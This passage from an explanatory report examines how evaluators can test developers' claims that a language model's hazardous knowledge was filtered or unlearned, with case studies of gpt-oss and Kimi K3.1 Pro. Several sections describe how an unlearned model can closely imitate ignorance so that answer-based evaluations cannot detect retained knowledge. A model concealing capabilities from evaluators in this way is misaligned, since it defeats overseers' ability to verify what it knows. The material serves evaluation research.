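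Cong and colleagues compared EASE with a retrained model on TOFU, using a score for how probable false answers are relative to the true one. The KL divergence between the unlearned and retrained models' score distributions was 0.016 nats for EASE, 0.050 for ULD (an earlier method that also subtracts scores) and 0.268 for SimNPO (a variant of NPO). KL divergence is the average log likelihood ratio per question, so someone who knew both distributions exactly would need about 190 independent questions to reach a typical likelihood ratio of 20 against EASE, 60 against ULD and 11 against SimNPO. The estimates are uncertain and cover only one kind of score.

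EASE still left a possible sign of unlearning in a smaller model. On 232 questions that each asked about one forgotten and one retained author, the retrained model's answers had a word overlap of 0.282 with the forgotten answers, compared with 0.245 for the EASE model's answers. Some overlap is normal because answers share names and common phrases. Cong and colleagues count lower overlap as better, but a model that perfectly imitated the retrained one would also have scored 0.282.

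The method also depends on knowing which retained material is closest to the forget set. When the researchers chose retained material at random instead, a score combining forgetting and usefulness fell from 0.59 to 0.34. TOFU has a clear list of authors to keep, but the boundary between hazardous virology and ordinary biology is much harder to draw.

### An almost perfect imitation

EASE imitates ignorance fairly closely, even though the original model is still running underneath with all its knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single model could also retain its knowledge while matching an ignorant model almost exactly.

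The experiments used pairs of models trained from scratch. In the language experiment, a model of 100 million parameters was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and its counterpart, which never learned Korean, was trained on only the English. In the arithmetic experiment, a model of 300 million parameters learned all four operations, and its counterpart learned only addition and subtraction. Both arithmetic models were also trained on English text.

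The researchers then trained each informed model to reproduce the next-token probabilities of its never-learned counterpart, on text that included the Korean or the multiplication and division. They trained a network with random starting weights in the same way. For both, the divergence from the never-learned model approached zero.

Finally, they trained all three models on the missing subject (Korean, or multiplication and division) for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, and recorded the best result at each stage. The formerly informed model learned much faster than the never-learned model at every learning rate. The fresh network learned about as slowly as the never-learned model. The formerly informed model had therefore kept something useful that its answers no longer showed.

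The results of tests based on answers, whether they use multiple choice, rewording or worked examples, depend only on the probabilities a model gives to possible replies. If two models give the same probabilities for every prompt, every result is equally likely from both, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many questions the evaluator asks. If the probabilities differ slightly, the evaluator needs more questions as the divergence shrinks. Ren and colleagues define unlearning as a match with the retrained model's outputs, so a model can meet their definition while its knowledge remains recoverable.

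But Lee and colleagues didn't show that the models matched on every prompt. The divergence was an average over text like the training data, and it could be larger on rare prompts. A mixture of languages or an unusual format might still have revealed the knowledge of Korean. They measured only relearning, so we don't know whether the prompting tests in earlier sections would have told the models apart.

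One example is enough to show that matching outputs don't guarantee that the knowledge is absent, whatever the size of the models. Size matters much more for whether a developer could do the same to a commercial model. Lee and colleagues had a never-learned model to copy, and in the language experiment, copying it took a full pass through the training text. Both would be expensive for a large developer, and the imitations made without a never-learned model are all less exact.

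Korean and multiplication are also broad skills, not sets of facts. A model that once read Korean may relearn it quickly because it still represents Korean characters well, even if it has lost most of the vocabulary. Faster relearning shows that something useful remained, but not that the model would have kept a fact like the metal in Tarrow blue. Deeb and Roger retrained models on some facts and then checked unrelated ones, which gives better evidence about facts.

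### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, and developers already use it to make models cheaper to run. The fresh network distilled from the never-learned model had ended up close to real ignorance, so Lee and colleagues asked whether an ordinary unlearned model could serve as the teacher instead. They trained models to unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division, using gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model's predictions as even as possible. They then distilled each unlearned model into a fresh network of the same design.

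The new student networks behaved like their teachers but relearned the missing subject much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The method worked less well when the teacher's own unlearning had gone poorly. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly and had lost much of its ability to add and subtract, and its student resisted relearning less than the other students did.

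A released model can therefore lack knowledge that its developer trained into an earlier model. If a developer trains one model on documents saying that copper colours Tarrow blue, applies an unlearning method to it, and then trains a second model only on the first one's answers, the second model may hold almost nothing about copper. Evidence that a developer used an unlearning method therefore doesn't show that the knowledge can still be recovered from the released model.

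Full distillation takes about as much computation as training again. Lee and colleagues also tried a less demanding version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. With the heaviest damage they tried, UNDO resisted relearning as well as filtering did, with 60% to 80% of the computation. The results were weaker on WMDP, where they used Gemma-2-2B. With light damage, the repaired model relearned more slowly, but its MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. With heavier damage, MMLU fell to 25%, chance level. The repair used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training, so a developer with more computing power might do better.

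### Filtered models that look suppressed

The opposite mistake is to accuse a developer of hiding knowledge that the model never had. This could happen with the distilled networks. In the language experiment, unlearning raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4 nats in the teacher with evened-out predictions. That is almost exactly the loss from giving equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Its student learned to make the same flat predictions. Someone who saw those probabilities would reasonably suspect suppression, although the student had little knowledge of Korean left to suppress.

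Added safeguards can also make a filtered model look as if knowledge was suppressed, as circuit breaking did with the filtered Deep Ignorance models. Nobody seems to have tested how often evaluators confuse unlearned models with filtered models that have safeguards.

Filtered models could often be mistaken for unlearned ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of unlearned models show refusals, garbling or an unusually low score on the topic, and that 60% of filtered models do too because their developers added safeguards. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.5, so these signs would be weak evidence of unlearning.

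Recovered facts, such as the opening years of the Tarrow workshops, are much better evidence against a claim of filtering, because no safeguard can make a model supply facts that were filtered out of its training data. If the claim is true, the model must have searched the web or the filter must have missed some documents.

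## Judging a developer's claim from several signs

When a developer says that it filtered hazardous data, an evaluator first has to work out what the statement implies about the model's answers. Public statements tend to be like "We removed documents about Tarrow glazes", which implies very little because it would be true even if the developer removed one document in ten. A more specific statement, such as "The model never learned how Tarrow glazes get their colours", implies that the model will score no better than an ignorant one in any format.

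Measuring a filter's effect requires comparing the released model with the same model trained without the filter, and outsiders almost never have the unfiltered version. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers left certain viruses out of the training data. Further training on those viruses improved some of the model's hazardous abilities, but nobody knows how well it would have performed without the filter.

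### OpenAI's statement about gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two reasoning models with public weights. OpenAI filtered harmful content, particularly hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from their training text by reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. It then trained the models to refuse unsafe requests. O'Brien and colleagues count OpenAI among the developers that give no details of their filtering.

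The companion paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap. It reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After further training to stop both models refusing, the two did about equally well on biology, and the researchers concluded that the cut had no substantial effect. But o4-mini is a different model, so the comparison could miss a small effect.

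Halving the data was unlikely to stop the model from learning a fact. If OpenAI dropped documents at random, a fact that appeared in 500 documents would still appear in about 250, and one that appeared in only three would disappear just one time in eight.

An outsider can check whether gpt-oss is unusually weak in the filtered subjects. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores on all three parts of WMDP for four models, including Meta's own Code World Model (CWM):

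| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | 69.0% |
| CWM | 78.1% | 64.6% | 63.6% |

If the filter had removed the knowledge that WMDP tests, gpt-oss should do worse than its peers in biology and chemistry. Instead, it is weakest in cybersecurity, which the filter didn't target. A gap in biology and chemistry should also be easy to see in a model this large. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites two studies in which filtering lowered scores more in larger language models, though neither went beyond 5 billion parameters.

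The biology score is imperfect evidence. WMDP had been public for about three months when gpt-oss's training data ended in June 2024, so the model may have seen the questions. The other developers may have filtered their data too. Still, 86% is far above the 55% that Llama 3.3 70B reached from the answer options alone, so gpt-oss has very probably learned most of this material. That doesn't contradict OpenAI, which never claimed in its statement that the model was ignorant. WMDP leaves out sensitive information, so a filter could remove the most dangerous documents and barely affect the score. The published scores don't show whether OpenAI's filter did this.

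Refusals could easily lead an outsider to the opposite conclusion. Wallace and colleagues report that the released model scored zero on a long-form test about biological threats because it refused to answer. According to Meta, it refused only 0.6% of the questions on WMDP-Bio. It also rarely declines when it doesn't know the answer. OpenAI reports that it answered 16.8% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 78.2% wrongly, so it declined the other 5%. The zero therefore reflects refusal training. Versions that OpenAI had trained not to refuse did well on the long-form test, but they could search the web, so their scores don't show what the model remembered.

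### Moonshot's statement about Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the model's training. In results Moonshot published from its own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version that kept this material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

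A model that scores 81% has lost some capability but still has much of it, since the tasks aren't multiple choice and a model without the skill would score close to zero. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the uncut version's 57-point gain over K3.

The percentages may understate the effect of the cuts, though. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a success rate of $p$ per attempt would give a score of $1-(1-p)^3$. The two scores would then correspond to per-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%. These figures are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty.

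Moonshot's statement also covers less of the training than it may seem to. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, and Maier places the corpus cuts in mid-training, which follows the main pretraining. K3.1 Pro therefore probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. If the statement is accurate, the model should be somewhat worse at hacking than its coding ability would suggest, but still know a great deal about security.

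An outsider can't check the 90.5% without the uncut version, but can check the improvement over K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes earlier tests of K3 by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) gives K3's overall score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models. Running K3.1 Pro on the same test would show whether its hacking ability rose as much as Moonshot reports, but not how much further it would have risen without the cuts.

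An outsider could also compare K3.1 Pro with models that are equally good at general coding. If it does clearly worse on security tasks, that would fit Moonshot's account, although other differences in training could have the same effect.

### The order of testing

Before seeing any answers, the evaluator should write down the claim, the competing explanations, the questions, the scoring rules and the results that would count for each explanation. The evaluator should also estimate the likelihood ratios in advance, because people are tempted to overrate a striking result once they have seen it. Fixing the tests beforehand also prevents the evaluator from running many tests and reporting only the one that looks significant by luck.

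Next, the evaluator should measure the ignorance standard, for example with questions about made-up glazes, before asking the model anything about Tarrow. An evaluator who already knows the Tarrow score could unintentionally make the questions for the standard just hard enough to give the expected result.

The cheap tests come next, and a few hundred questions are enough for all of them. The evaluator records the multiple-choice score, the share of valid answers, refusals, claims not to know and garbled text. The results determine which explanations remain and what to test next:

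| Result of the cheap tests | Main explanations left | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Score well above the standard | The model learned the material | None, unless the evaluator suspects leaked test questions |
| Score at the standard, with ordinary mistakes | Never learned, or carefully unlearned | Arbitrary facts in free text, in several languages |
| Score below the standard, or garbled text | Unlearned, or never learned with a safeguard added | Questions that describe the topic without naming it |
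| Mostly refusals | Refusal training, with or without the knowledge | Accuracy on reworded versions of the declined questions |

A test is useful at this stage only if the remaining explanations predict different results. In the third row, for example, an open-book test would add little, because circuit breaking can make a model fail it with or without filtering. Recovering arbitrary facts from the model would show that it had learned them.

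### Combining three signs

Suppose a developer claims to have filtered out every document about Tarrow glazes. The evaluator considers two explanations: the model learned the facts and later training suppressed them, or it never learned them. The evaluator starts with a 20% probability of suppression (odds of 1 to 4), based on experience with similar claims.

The tests then find three signs. All the figures in this example are invented:

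| Sign | Suppressed models that show it | Never-learned models that show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice score below the standard | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Garbled text on Tarrow only | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Correct answers when the question omits the name | 20% | 10% | 2 |

The figures for never-learned models aren't lower because some developers add safeguards to filtered models, and some filters miss documents that don't use the name. If the signs are independent within each group of models, the evaluator can multiply the ratios:

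$$\text{posterior odds}=\frac{1}{4}\times 4\times 3\times 2=6$$

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of about 86% that the knowledge was suppressed.

### When two signs share a cause

The first two signs are probably not independent. RMU and circuit breaking can lower a model's multiple-choice score and garble its writing at the same time, so an evaluator who has seen the low score should be less surprised by the garbling, whichever explanation is true.

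Suppose that 25 of every 100 suppressed models show both signs, and 5 of every 100 never-learned models do. Independence would have predicted only 12 and 1. The ratio for the pair is then 25/5, or 5, where multiplying the separate ratios gave 12. Another way to get this figure is to ask what the garbling adds once the score is known:

$$\underbrace{\frac{40\%}{10\%}}_{\text{low score}}\times\underbrace{\frac{25/40}{5/10}}_{\text{garbling, given the low score}}=4\times 1.25=5$$

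The garbling had a ratio of 3 on its own but adds only 1.25 after the low score. The posterior odds become

$$\frac{1}{4}\times 5\times 2=2.5$$

which is a probability of about 71%. Treating the signs as independent had overstated the odds by a factor of 2.4.

No study gives the real frequencies, so an evaluator will usually have to guess how closely two signs are related. If one change in training could plausibly cause both, a cautious choice is to count only the stronger sign, which would give odds of 2 to 1 here. The same problem affects rewordings of one test, so five versions that all avoid the word "Tarrow" are closer to one sign than to five.

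**Tests that find no sign of suppression also count.** If three other planned tests found none, and each had a ratio of 0.8, together they would roughly halve the odds, to about 1.3 to 1. Leaving them out would bias the result towards suppression.

The ratios are also uncertain. If the ratios of 5 for the pair and 2 for the third sign could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the posterior odds could be anywhere from 0.6 to 10, which is a probability of 38% to 91%. The evaluator should report that range and give the likelihood ratios separately from the prior odds, so that a reader who trusts the developer more or less than the evaluator does can redo the calculation with different prior odds.

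### Reporting a mixed verdict

There is often a third possibility, that the model never learned some of the facts and was trained not to reveal others. This can happen when a developer filters its data imperfectly and then trains the model to refuse questions about whatever the filter missed. A single probability of suppression for the whole topic would then be misleading.

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions about Tarrow glazes. The evaluator rewords all 100, and the model now answers 80 of them and gets 28 right. Guessing alone would get about 16 right. On 80 questions about other, equally obscure glazes, the model gets 56 right. After the correction for guessing, it appears to know 19% of the Tarrow facts and 63% of the others.

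This could mean that a filter removed most of the Tarrow documents but missed a few, or that the developer filtered nothing and rewording recovered only part of what the model knows. To help decide, the evaluator can search a public collection of web text for the facts the model knows. If nearly all of them appear in one potter's memoir that never mentions the name Tarrow, and the model knows almost nothing from other documents, a filter that missed the memoir is the better explanation. If the facts are scattered across many documents that all use the name, suppression becomes more likely. Nobody seems to have tested this method on models whose training history is known.

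If the facts do come mostly from the memoir, the verdict could look like this:

| Part of the topic | Did the model learn it? | Did later training change its answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the memoir | Yes | Yes, it refuses questions that name Tarrow |
| Other recipes | Probably not | Yes, it refuses these too |
| History of the Ostrey kilns | Yes | No sign of it |
| Firing temperatures | Undetermined, because it refused every version | Yes |

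The developer's statement has to be judged separately. "We filtered our data" would probably be true of this model, but "the model doesn't know about Tarrow glazes" would be false.

### When the verdict is "undetermined"

Before testing, an evaluator should set the odds needed for a verdict. With a threshold of 5 to 1, the mistaken calculation would have led to a finding of suppression, while the corrected one leaves the question undetermined. The verdict should also be "undetermined" if other plausible likelihood ratios would change it, as they would here.

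Asking more questions can help when the samples were too small, but it won't if the remaining explanations predict the same answers, as when a model refuses every version of every question or a developer has made it imitate ignorance closely. An undetermined verdict doesn't support the developer's claim, and the evaluator should state what further information could settle the question.

Often only the developer has that information. It could publish how much text it removed and at what stage, along with scores for the same model trained with and without the filter. Maier suggests asking other developers for the comparison that Moonshot published. Such a comparison would be more useful if it included a test that outsiders can run, because they could then confirm at least the released model's score.
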